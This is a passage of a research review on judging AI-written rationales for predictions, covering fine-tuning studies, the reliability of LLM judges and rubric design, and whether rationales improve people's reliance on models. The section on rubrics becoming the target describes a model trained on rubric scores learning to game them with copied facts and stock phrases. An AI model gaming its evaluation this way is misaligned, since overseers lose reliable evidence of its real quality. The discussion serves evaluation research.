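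With lenders approving 75% of loans, this gives 58% for the raw model and 87% for the tuned one. If participants always picked the approval when the models disagreed, and otherwise chose at random, the tuned model would win about 65% of comparisons even if the writing were no different. It actually won 78%, which suggests that the writing also helped, although the applications in the survey may not have been typical. Comparing only the pairs where both models made the same decision would give a much clearer answer.

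As a side effect of the first two training stages, the messages to applicants became less polite, and their reading level rose from about seventh grade (6.9) to above ninth grade (9.4). Cheng and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct decisions caused this, but imitating GPT-5 could also have contributed, because the comparison covers both stages. The third stage lowered the reading level to 6.0 and hardly changed the decisions. The same model can therefore sound more or less like a specialist while making nearly the same decisions, which is another reason not to judge specialisation by style.

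The study didn't test a model with a glossary or examples in its prompt, or one trained on decisions alone. Its results support the claim that loan professionals preferred the tuned system as a whole, but don't establish whether they were responding to better decisions, GPT-5's style or better use of each file.

### A chatbot for battery health

Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-13b, to explain another program's predictions, whereas the model in the credit study explained its own decisions. The program predicts a battery's state of health, meaning its condition compared with when it was new. Llama-2-13b receives the prediction with a SHAP table and answers questions about it in a chat.

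The researchers trained the model first on articles about batteries and SHAP, then on a summary of general patterns in the SHAP values, and finally on questions with correct answers. After each step, they measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the words of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

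Training on the articles lowered perplexity from 8.94 to 7.91 on a battery text and from 5.76 to 5.32 on a guide to SHAP. Training on the summary of general patterns made almost no difference. Training on the questions and answers lowered the loss, a related measure of error, from 2.31 to 1.12 on test questions generated in the same way as the training questions.

Bokstaller and colleagues conclude that prompting alone could not have provided the accuracy and understanding their task needs, but they did not test a prompt with a glossary or examples. Perplexity is also a poor measure of expertise because, as *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* points out, it averages over every word, including those unrelated to the field. The large drop in loss may partly reflect the fixed layout that the training and test answers shared. Bokstaller and colleagues also mention that the tuned chatbot sometimes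 made things up and had trouble with specialist terms, despite its lower perplexity.

They then surveyed 61 people. Each participant saw a SHAP plot of a battery prediction, then a screenshot of the untuned chatbot's explanation, then one of the tuned chatbot's. The tuned chatbot scored best for clarity, ease of interpretation and mental effort, and its lead was largest among people who knew little about AI.

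Using the same order for everyone increases order effects, though Bokstaller and colleagues say they did it to minimise them. Participants had already studied the same SHAP values twice by the time they reached the tuned chatbot's text, so any explanation in third place might have seemed clearer. Half of the participants should have seen the tuned text before the untuned one.

The survey also seems to have used a single prediction, so its 61 opinions can show that people liked that explanation, but not that the tuned model generally writes better ones. A bootstrap over the participants would not fix this, because every resample would contain the same battery.

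### When the tuned model has learned the layout

Automatic comparisons often measure how much a rationale resembles a reference text, and fine-tuning can raise that score just by teaching the model how the references are laid out. ROUGE is a family of such measures. The simplest version is:

ROUGE = words shared with the reference / words in the reference

Suppose the reference rationale for the loan applicant is "The applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 45% and two late payments indicate an elevated probability of default." A tuned model that writes the same sentence with 28% instead of 45% shares 15 of its 16 words and scores 0.94. A base model might write "Debts take almost half of this person's income, and they paid late twice last year, so there is a real chance of trouble." This is true, but it shares only "of" (twice), "and" and "late" with the reference, so it scores 0.25.

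In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) achieved a large real increase in ROUGE by fine-tuning Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to explain logical rules in plain English. The rules describe patterns in databases of facts, such as that a luxury resort is in the high-end price range. One database covers general knowledge, and the other covers drugs, diseases and proteins. For each database, the researchers used 400 rules with explanations for training and 50 for the final test.

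| Measure of overlap with the reference | General, base | General, tuned | Biomedical, base | Biomedical, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

BLEU also measures shared words and phrases, and METEOR gives credit for synonyms. ROUGE rose from 0.02 to 0.78, which the researchers attribute to successful adaptation to the biomedical field.

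The model's learning the format of the reference explanations is at least as likely to account for much of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted those references, and the tuned model had been trained on 400 texts in the same style. The biomedical database has only five types of entity and 51 types of relation, so explanations based on it probably follow a few sentence patterns. A model that learned those patterns would share most of its words with the references even if it sometimes named the wrong protein.

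The base model's ROUGE score of 0.02 is also odd, because a model that shared almost no words with the references could hardly have scored 0.38 on BLEU and 0.36 on METEOR. Different versions of ROUGE count single words, pairs of words or longer sequences, and Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li do not say which one they used. A version that counts sequences could give a very low score to text that uses many of the references' words in a different order.

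The researchers had people rate the larger models' explanations for correctness and clarity, but not the tuned Zephyr's. A simple check would be to add three reference explanations to the base model's prompt and score its output again. If its ROUGE score rose to 0.6, say, most of the increase from fine-tuning would be due to format. People could then rate the correctness of both models' explanations to find out whether training had improved anything else.

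### Better predictions from random words

As further evidence, developers sometimes report that a model predicts better after training on rationales than after training on numbers alone. This improvement doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned the reasons. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the explanations in the training data with random words.

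Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations to give ratings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as naturalness. The training data included either the ratings alone or the ratings with written explanations. Averaged over seven test sets for naturalness, the squared error was about 31% lower when the training data included explanations.

They then trained models on several kinds of nonsense. Some of it was words drawn at random from all the real explanations, and some was words drawn only from explanations of conversations with the same rating. Models trained on either kind rated conversations better than the model trained on ratings alone, but not as well as the model trained on real explanations. Random dictionary words helped little, and on several test sets they made no difference or slightly increased the error.

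Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that stops a model from memorising its training examples. But noise can't be the whole reason they help, because dictionary words are noise too. The nonsense that helped used words from the real explanations. When those words came from explanations with the same rating, they also carried information about that rating, since words such as "robotic" presumably appear more often with low ratings.

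Better predictions after training on rationales are weak evidence that the lender's model has learned the reasoning in them, because part of the gain may come from the vocabulary alone. As a control, the lender could also train a model on the same rationales with the words in random order. If that model predicted default nearly as well as the tuned one, the arguments in the rationales would have contributed little.

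### Changes that readers do not notice

Training can also change how an explanation relates to the model while the text looks much the same. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used an attribution method to score how much each word of a question influenced a model's answer and how much it influenced the model's explanation. They then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the words with the most influence on the answer also tended to have the most influence on the explanation.

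The model wrote five explanations for each question. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, the method Zhao and Daumé used, to train the model to favour the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. On one set of common-sense questions, this raised the average correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.18 to 0.21.

Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 for the base models and 2.88 for the tuned ones. The ratings were meant only to check that training had not damaged the writing, and they support that conclusion. They could not have detected an improvement, because the base models were already within 0.08 of the maximum. A blind preference test might well have come out near 50%, and anyone relying on it would have concluded that training had changed nothing.

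Admoni and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations, without the bad ones for contrast. The average correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.11, even though they had chosen the training explanations for the property it measures. A lender who trains a model on good loan officers' rationales could have the same problem if the model learns the officers' phrasing without relying on the same facts.

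The meaning of the higher correlation is less clear. Training with one attribution method did little to improve the correlation measured with another. When two methods ranked the same five explanations, they agreed on the best one only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement between the methods moderate.

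In one condition of their experiment, the base model answered the questions and the tuned model explained those answers. The average correlation was 0.20, so most of the gain remained even though the answers had not changed. The lender could compare rationales the same way, by having both models explain the base model's 18%. Neither set of rationales would then benefit from a better prediction, but the tuned model's rationales would not be evidence of how it makes its own predictions.

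### Explaining an untrained predictor

A language model that explains another program's numbers may know enough about the field to write a convincing rationale without using the program's output. *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a program that predicts how well chemicals dissolve. A language model turns the program's SHAP values, decision rules and prediction into a short narrative. In a survey, 22 chemists rated the quality of these narratives 3.75 out of 5 on average, but a chemist could give the same rating to a good textbook answer unrelated to the program.

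The researchers therefore made a second, untrained copy of the program with random settings. They ran the same prompts with evidence from each copy, and an LLM judge scored how closely the two narratives agreed, from 1 to 5. If the language model were relying on general chemistry, the narratives should have been similar.

| Agreement between the narratives (30 samples) | Average score |
|---|---|
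| Conclusion | 1.37 |
| Reasoning | 1.53 |
| Causes named | 1.90 |
| Topics covered | 2.53 |
| Mean of the four | 1.83 |

These low scores are good evidence that the language model did not ignore what the program gave it. Ramani and colleagues call the narratives strictly faithful to the evidence, but the test can't establish that, because the language model is also given the predicted solubility. If one copy predicts that a drug dissolves easily and the other predicts that it barely dissolves, the conclusions must differ, and a language model could use general chemistry to justify either.

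The comparison also lacks a baseline, because the researchers do not report how well two narratives agree when the language model explains the same evidence from the trained program twice. A score of 1.83 would be striking if those pairs scored 4.5, but if they scored only 2.5, much of the disagreement would be ordinary variation between runs.

A lender could avoid both problems by keeping the prediction fixed and changing only the evidence. Suppose the original SHAP table attributes 7 points of the 18% to debts and 4 to late payments, and the altered table swaps those values. A language model that uses the table should now name late payments as the main reason, while one that relies on general knowledge of lending may still name debts. The lender would run each table several times with the base and tuned models and count how often the swap changes the main reason. If it did so less often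 for the tuned model, fine-tuning would have made the model rely more on what is usually true of borrowers and less on the evidence about this one.

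## Can rubric scores from a language model judge be trusted?

A lender who wants to compare thousands of rationales will usually have an LLM judge score them against a rubric. The judge will return a score for almost any text on almost any criterion, even one too vague to measure anything. The lender can therefore learn little from the scores until someone has tested both the rubric and the judge.

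### From a criterion to an average

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items.

A lender's first attempt might be an analytic rubric with three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The prompt for the judge should contain the loan file, the predicted 18%, one rationale, the criteria with a description of each score, and the format for the answer. Without the file, the judge could not know that rationale B gives the wrong debt ratio. Here are some invented scores:

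| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses domain knowledge | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gives specific reasons | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Is easy to read | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

B scores highest, although the judge has arguably followed its instructions, because B uses the language of lending and its reasons are specific, though false. The average score also doesn't distinguish A from C. C describes an 18% risk as negligible, but no criterion covers that fault.

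The lender can replace "uses domain knowledge" with items that say which facts matter and which way they should count. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source program that combines such items using weights, with negative weights for faults:

score = sum of the weights of all items marked "yes" / sum of the positive weights

The program raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

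| Item | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the debt burden as 45% of income | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Presents the late payments as raising the risk | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Presents the steady job as lowering the risk | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Describes a risk that fits 18% | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| States something about the applicant that the file does not support | −3 | no | yes | no |
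| Score | | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0/6 = 0.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The fourth item still needs a boundary. The lender could tell the judge to accept "about one in five" and "a real chance", and to reject "negligible" and "likely to default".

The scores also depend on the choice of weights. With a penalty of 1 instead of 3, B would score 0.33. C gets a fairly high 0.67 even though no lender should send it out, so the lender may want to make the fourth item compulsory. The rubric also has no item for faithfulness, which a judge cannot test without running the model.

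### Nine criteria under two judges

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested how much scores on different criteria depend on the judge and on the evidence it receives. Four models sorted photographs into classes, such as dog breeds and flower species, after seeing one or five labelled examples of each class. The models explained their choices in prose, as lists of visible features, as if-then rules, and as axioms in a formal logic.

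The main judge, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria in a single response. It received the photograph but not the labelled examples. A second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored the explanations twice, once with the same evidence and once with the labelled examples added. All three set-ups produced valid scores for 3,504 explanations. Three researchers also scored a sample of 192 explanations by hand, with two researchers per explanation.

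"Textual groundedness" means that the rationale covers what is important in the picture, and "hallucination-free" is close to input grounding. "Discriminativeness" means that the features the rationale mentions distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives.

The table gives the main judge's average scores, followed by rank correlations between different sets of scores.

| Criterion | Average, other formats | Average, axioms | GPT and Qwen, same evidence | Qwen without and with examples | GPT and people |
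|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.92–4.99 | 3.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Specificity | 3.73–4.14 | 2.85 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Discriminativeness | 3.62–3.91 | 3.10 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Textual groundedness | 3.62–3.70 | 2.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Conciseness | 4.81–4.97 | 4.94 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Logical coherence | 4.72–4.89 | 2.97 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Hallucination-free | 4.46–4.81 | 4.40 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
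| Instruction following | 4.43–4.82 | 3.05 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Concept counting | 4.37–4.68 | 4.20 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The rankings held up best for comprehensibility, specificity and discriminativeness, but even a rank correlation of 0.63 means that two sets of scores put about 28% of pairs in opposite orders, assuming bell-shaped scores without ties. The rankings held up worst for concept counting, where the correlation between the two judge models was 0.17. That corresponds to about 44% of pairs in opposite orders, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that the two models disagree about what counts as a concept.

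The researchers attribute the lower agreement on textual groundedness and hallucinations to the missing examples, since a judge cannot check a comparison with pictures it has not received. That is plausible, but Qwen's two sets of conciseness scores agreed even less (0.32), and judging conciseness doesn't require the extra pictures. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers would have had to measure by running Qwen twice on identical evidence.

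They attribute the low agreement on conciseness, instruction following and logical coherence to the axioms, and write that these correlations recover considerably without the axioms. But only the correlation for conciseness rose, from 0.32 to 0.37. Instruction following fell from 0.34 to 0.30 and logical coherence from 0.50 to 0.48.

Scores clustered near the maximum on several criteria. Every format except the axioms averaged at least 4.9 for comprehensibility and 4.7 for logical coherence. This clustering makes a judge look accurate when accuracy is measured by the average gap between its scores and people's. The main judge's conciseness scores differed from people's by only 0.2 points on average, the smallest gap of all, but the rank correlation was 0.50. A judge that gave every explanation a 5 might come about as close without distinguishing any of them.

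The axioms may also explain much of the judge's agreement with people. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.60 as substantial, and six of the nine criteria reached it. Axioms scored at least half a point below every other format on those six, and about the same as the rest on the other three. Axioms made up a quarter of the sample that people scored, so a judge could reach a good correlation largely by marking down formal logic. Marking down formal logic would not help a lender choose between two rationales in plain English.

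### What agreement between judges can show

If two competent judges disagree about a criterion, either at least one is wrong or the criterion is unclear, and the lender should find out which before using the scores. Agreement is harder to interpret. Two judges could both give B a 5 for domain knowledge because they respond to the same vocabulary.

Two judges can also rank rationales in the same order but give them different scores. GPT's discriminativeness scores averaged 0.42 points below those Qwen gave with the extra examples. A lender who accepted only rationales scored 4 or above would accept a different set under each judge.

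Even the ranking of systems can depend on the judge when their scores are close. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge reports from three AI research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.53. Both ranked Google's system above OpenAI's, but the gap was statistically clear only with Sonnet 4.5 as judge. The original benchmark used the older Sonnet 3.5 as judge, and OpenAI's system scored higher than Google's, 0.703 to 0.693.

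Repeated runs of one judge should not count as separate opinions, because their answers can be nearly identical. For *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues asked 38 people to rate explanations of a program that classifies iris flowers, and collected 38 responses each from GPT-4o and Mistral. They tested whether ratings differed between types of explanation using the F statistic, which compares the differences between types with the variation among raters. For ratings of understandability, F was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o, mostly because GPT-4o's ratings varied so little between runs.

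GPT-4o's ratings also matched people's better for some kinds of explanation than for others. Its ratings did not differ clearly from people's on any of the five rating statements when explanations listed the importance of each feature, but they differed on four when explanations showed similar flowers. A judge whose ratings match people's for one kind of rationale may therefore need to be checked again for another.

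### Scores that change when the rationale does not

The main judge in the photograph study scored nine criteria in one response, which costs less than nine separate calls. But the score for one criterion can depend on the others scored with it, an effect that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. In that paper, models judged each medical conversation against up to ten yes-or-no criteria, first one at a time and then all together.

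Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways 88.7% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 73.3% of the time. Random variation cannot explain the changes, because repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time. All nine of Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched in 36% of conversations, close to the 34% expected if each verdict independently had an 88.7% chance of matching (0.887⁹). Reordering the criteria could also change a verdict.

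After marking B down for an invented bankruptcy, a judge using the loan rubric might be stricter about whether B's description of the risk fits 18%. The second score would then partly reflect the invented bankruptcy, and the total would count that fault twice.

The wording of a criterion can also reveal the likely verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's yes-or-no verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the answer being judged or the conversation it came from. The classifier scored above 0.5 on standard measures, and in some cases above 0.8, even after the researchers accounted for one verdict being more common than the other.

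This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are predictably harder to meet, like exam questions that a teacher expects most students to get wrong. The researchers therefore kept 1,000 conversations and answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

A coin toss would have flipped the verdict half the time. However, not every verdict should flip when a criterion is reversed. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". The judge was also a small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, so current judges may do much better.

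The third finding concerns the numbers on the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed rating scales so that, for example, 1 meant excellent instead of 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should then give a 4 to a text that it previously gave a 2. The researchers converted the reversed scores back, using 6 minus the score on a five-point scale, and counted how often they matched the originals. They also repeated the original scoring to measure ordinary variation:

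reversal effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

On a set of news summaries, reversing the scale lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement with its own scores by about 17 percentage points, from 97.7% between normal runs to 80.8% between normal and reversed runs. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the subtraction, the two judges would look equally reliable, because their normal and reversed scores agreed at nearly the same rate.

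Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and the effect exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations. For summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when they scored factual consistency, which they could check against the source, and more affected when they scored coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, was most affected on factual consistency. The majority result suggests that scores for a rubric item like "gives the debt burden as 45%" would change less with the scale than scores for "uses domain knowledge".

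### Length, position and self-preference

Language model judges favour some texts for reasons unrelated to quality. One example is position bias, in which a judge favours a text or an option because of where it appears in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* cites evidence that this bias persisted across 12 judge models and more than 100,000 judgements, and that its direction depended on the model rather than on chance.

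Length bias is a preference for longer texts. Rao and Callison-Burch's program does not specifically correct for it, and one of their results shows why a lender should check for it. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the chatbot replies that were too short according to the reference labels, but only 14% of those that were too long.

A model may also favour text it wrote. Rao and Callison-Burch had either Gemini or GPT-5.4 improve the instructions for a third model that writes peer reviews, and Gemini scored the resulting reviews. The average score was 0.85 with Gemini's instructions and 0.86 with GPT-5.4's, so there was no obvious favouritism. But this is limited evidence, because each condition used different samples of reviews and feedback, and Gemini had not written the reviews. A lender can avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a different model family than the models being compared.

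### What the proposed remedies change

Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes interference between criteria, but the five-item loan rubric would then need five calls per rationale. Separate calls don't make a vague criterion clearer, and B's confident style can still affect all five verdicts.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference* tests an option that needs less computation: training the judge to make its joint verdicts match its separate ones. Agreement on the medical conversations rose from 81.9% to 87.4% for Qwen3-8B but fell from 88.7% to 88.1% for Qwen3-32B. The separate verdicts come from the judge itself rather than from human experts. If the judge wrongly accepts B's bankruptcy when asked about it alone, successful training will make it accept the bankruptcy in its joint verdicts too.

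Another remedy is to make the judge support each "yes" with a quotation from the loan file, and have a program check that the quoted line exists. This would catch invented quotations but not real ones that are irrelevant. Also, no single quotation can prove that a rationale leaves something out.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines required evidence with two other remedies. Its system, RULERS, first turns a rubric into a fixed checklist so that the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric for each text. The judge then supports its checklist answers with evidence. Finally, RULERS calibrates the results by learning from 200 human-scored texts how the checklist answers correspond to the human scale.

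The table shows how closely the scores GPT-4o-mini gives as the judge agree with human scores. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones.

| | Student essays | Summaries | Essays by English learners | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Without the fixed checklist | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
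| Without evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Without the final calibration step | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Every removal lowered agreement on every dataset, but many of the differences were within the reported margins of error. The version without the final step still used a regression fitted to human scores, so its results don't show how the system would do without any human labels. For summaries, the simple method did slightly better than the full system with only 100 human scores (0.37 against 0.34).

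Calibrating a judge against human scores corrects it if it is generally too strict or too generous. If calibration only shifts or stretches the scale, it can't fix the order when the judge wrongly scores rationale B above rationale A. Calibration also copies the standards of the people who supplied the scores. If they gave B high marks because it sounded professional, a calibrated judge would do the same.

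Kim and colleagues propose scoring each text with the scale in both directions and averaging the results. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but usually by less than 0.02. Averaging any two runs removes some random variation, so reversing the scale may explain only part of the improvement.

Using several judges should help when their errors differ. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this and other remedies on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The standard set-up shuffles the answer options and gives the judge three scored examples. The other rows show the change in accuracy from this set-up, in percentage points.

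| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Without scored examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| With three or five runs of the same judge | at most +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than any of the remedies. A majority vote among the three models was right 57.1% of the time, worse than Gemini alone, presumably because the two weaker judges could outvote it. Each set-up ran only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so accuracy here means agreement with those labels.

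Scored examples looked more useful for judging chemistry students' answers that teaching staff had graded. Across 819 verdicts, five examples raised Gemini's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 verdicts and changed 32 from right to wrong.

Finally, the judge can be allowed to abstain. This reduces forced guesses when evidence is missing, but the effect on the total depends on how the program treats abstentions. Suppose the judge is unsure whether C's "negligible" fits 18% and abstains on that item. If the program skips the item, C's score becomes 4/4 = 1.00, because its only fault is left out. If the program counts the abstention as a failure, C's score stays at 4/6. Rao and Callison-Burch's program offers both options, but they did not test the effect of abstention separately. A lender who lets the judge abstain should report how often it did so on each item.

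### When the rubric becomes the target

If a lender puts its rubric in the writing model's prompt or rewards high scores in training, the scores will probably rise, but they will be weaker evidence of quality. SEF had this problem because its score counted the technical terms that the model was prompted to use.

Zhou and Shah (2022) made the underlying argument in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, before LLM judges were common. They argued that if a metric defines a good explanation, a program can search directly for the explanation with the highest score, so there is no need to invent explanation methods and then score them.

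They did this with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion measures from *ERASER*, for a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their program ranks the words in a review by trying each word in first place, keeping the 100 best partial rankings, then trying each remaining word in second place, and so on. The resulting explanations scored 0.74 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.68 for the best of five established methods. For sufficiency, where lower is better, they scored 0.020, compared with 0.033.

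Zhou and Shah found little sign that such explanations exploit the metric and are otherwise poor. The explanations did about as well as the established ones on most other tests, and adding random noise to the rankings did not sharply reduce their advantage.

Rubric scores for text offer less protection against gaming than deletion scores do. A search for a high deletion score has to find words that affect the model's output, but a judge with a rubric never runs the model. A lending model trained on the five-item rubric could learn to copy three facts from each file and add "there is a real chance of trouble" without changing how it arrives at its numbers.

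A second judge can partly show how much of an improvement is specific to the first. In Rao and Callison-Burch's peer-review experiment, Gemini scored the reviews, turned the failed criteria into feedback, and used it to revise the one-line instructions. The scores Gemini gave rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for instructions written by an expert. When GPT-5.4-mini scored a new set of reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instructions scored higher, at 0.78.

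The researchers also trained a small model with Gemini's rubric scores as the reward. Its average score on 81 test prompts rose by 0.039 when Gemini was the judge and by 0.023 when GPT-5.4-mini was, and the second gain could easily be chance. The first gain is probably too high, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model. GPT-5.4-mini scored newly generated answers, so the difference between the two gains may not be due to the change of judge.

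If a rubric omits an important property, a model trained on it can neglect that property, and changing the judge won't reveal the problem because the new judge uses the same rubric. A lender should therefore keep some rubric items out of the prompt and the training reward, and use them only for the final evaluation. Even if scores on those items improve, loan officers may not make better decisions.

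### Planting errors to test the judge

Zhou and Shah point out that their search cannot solve a test whose answer is hidden from the explanation method. In one such test, they gave film reviews random labels and inserted a word that matched the label, such as "excellent" or "terrible". A model trained on these reviews had to rely on the inserted words, so the researchers knew that a correct explanation should highlight them.

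Planted errors test a judge in a similar way. The lender starts with a rationale that loan officers have checked, changes one thing, and sees whether the right verdicts change. For rationale A and the five-item rubric, the correct results would be:

| Change to rationale A | Verdicts that should change | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.00 |
| "45%" becomes "28%" | debt burden, unsupported statement | 0.17 |
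| Add "a previous bankruptcy" | unsupported statement | 0.50 |
| "A real chance of trouble" becomes "a negligible risk" | risk that fits 18% | 0.67 |
| "Debt payments take 45% of this person's income" becomes "The debt-to-income ratio is 45%" | none | 1.00 |

If the score rises when only the vocabulary changes, the judge is rewarding jargon. The lender should also compare individual verdicts, because two mistakes could cancel out and leave the total correct.

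Bagaria and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 493 pairs of medical answers, where one answer was supposed to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the answers, and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers did check them. It is easier to be sure of the right verdict when a test makes small edits to rationales that people have already checked.

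The lender also needs to know how often the judge flags sound rationales. Suppose it catches 90% of planted errors but also flags 20% of sound rationales. If 50 of 1,000 real rationales contain an error, the judge will flag 45 of them along with 190 sound ones. Only 19% of its warnings will be correct, so loan officers may stop reading them.

Real errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones. A judge that flags "28%" in place of "45%" could still miss the error in a rationale that treats two late payments as trivial. The lender can make the test more realistic by taking mistakes that loan officers have found in real rationales and inserting them into sound ones.

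## Do highly rated rationales help people use a prediction?

Even if a judge caught every planted error, the lender still wouldn't know whether the rationales help anyone. Loan officers may like a rationale, and trust the 18% prediction more because of it, without making better decisions. A questionnaire can measure liking and trust, but the lender has to observe what officers do with good and bad predictions to learn whether their decisions improve.

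### Accepting good predictions and rejecting bad ones

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) take this to mean that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

One applicant's repayment can't show whether 18% was a good estimate, so the lender has to create some bad ones. Suppose officers review 100 files, each with the model's estimate. For half of them, the lender ran the model on a wrong debt figure. The officers see the correct file and either accept the estimate or send it back. Here are some invented results:

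| | Estimate only | Estimate and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Good estimates accepted | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Bad estimates accepted | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right decisions | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The rationales made officers more confident and more willing to accept any estimate, but no better at telling good ones from bad. If 80 of the 100 estimates had been good, the same acceptance rates would have raised the number of right decisions from 60 to 72, but only because officers accepted more estimates, both good and bad. Studies therefore need to report acceptance rates for good and bad estimates separately.

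This may be what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and explanations did not clearly help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again. This design allows two more precise measures:

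relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after good advice / all wrong first answers followed by good advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite bad advice / all right first answers followed by bad advice

Both leave out cases where the person already agreed with the advice, since those don't show whether the advice had any influence.

Officers can also accept a percentage partially. A common measure for this is:

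weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

An officer who first says 25%, sees the model's 18% and settles on 20% has moved 5 of the 7 points toward the model's estimate, a weight of 0.71. A high average weight shows only that officers follow the model. If they rely on it appropriately, the weight should be higher for good estimates than for bad ones.

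### What people like in a rationale

Li and colleagues studied why people prefer one rationale to another, using existing votes on pairs of chatbot responses. They kept 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 80 from the test set MT-Bench. Three language models scored the responses on 12 attributes, and the three lead authors scored a sample by hand. The researchers then trained a program to predict people's votes from these scores and used SHAP to find which attributes most influenced its predictions.

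This produced eight lists of the top five attributes, one for each dataset and source of scores. Correctness is in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Faithfulness is in only one, which makes sense because voters can't see how a model reached its answer.

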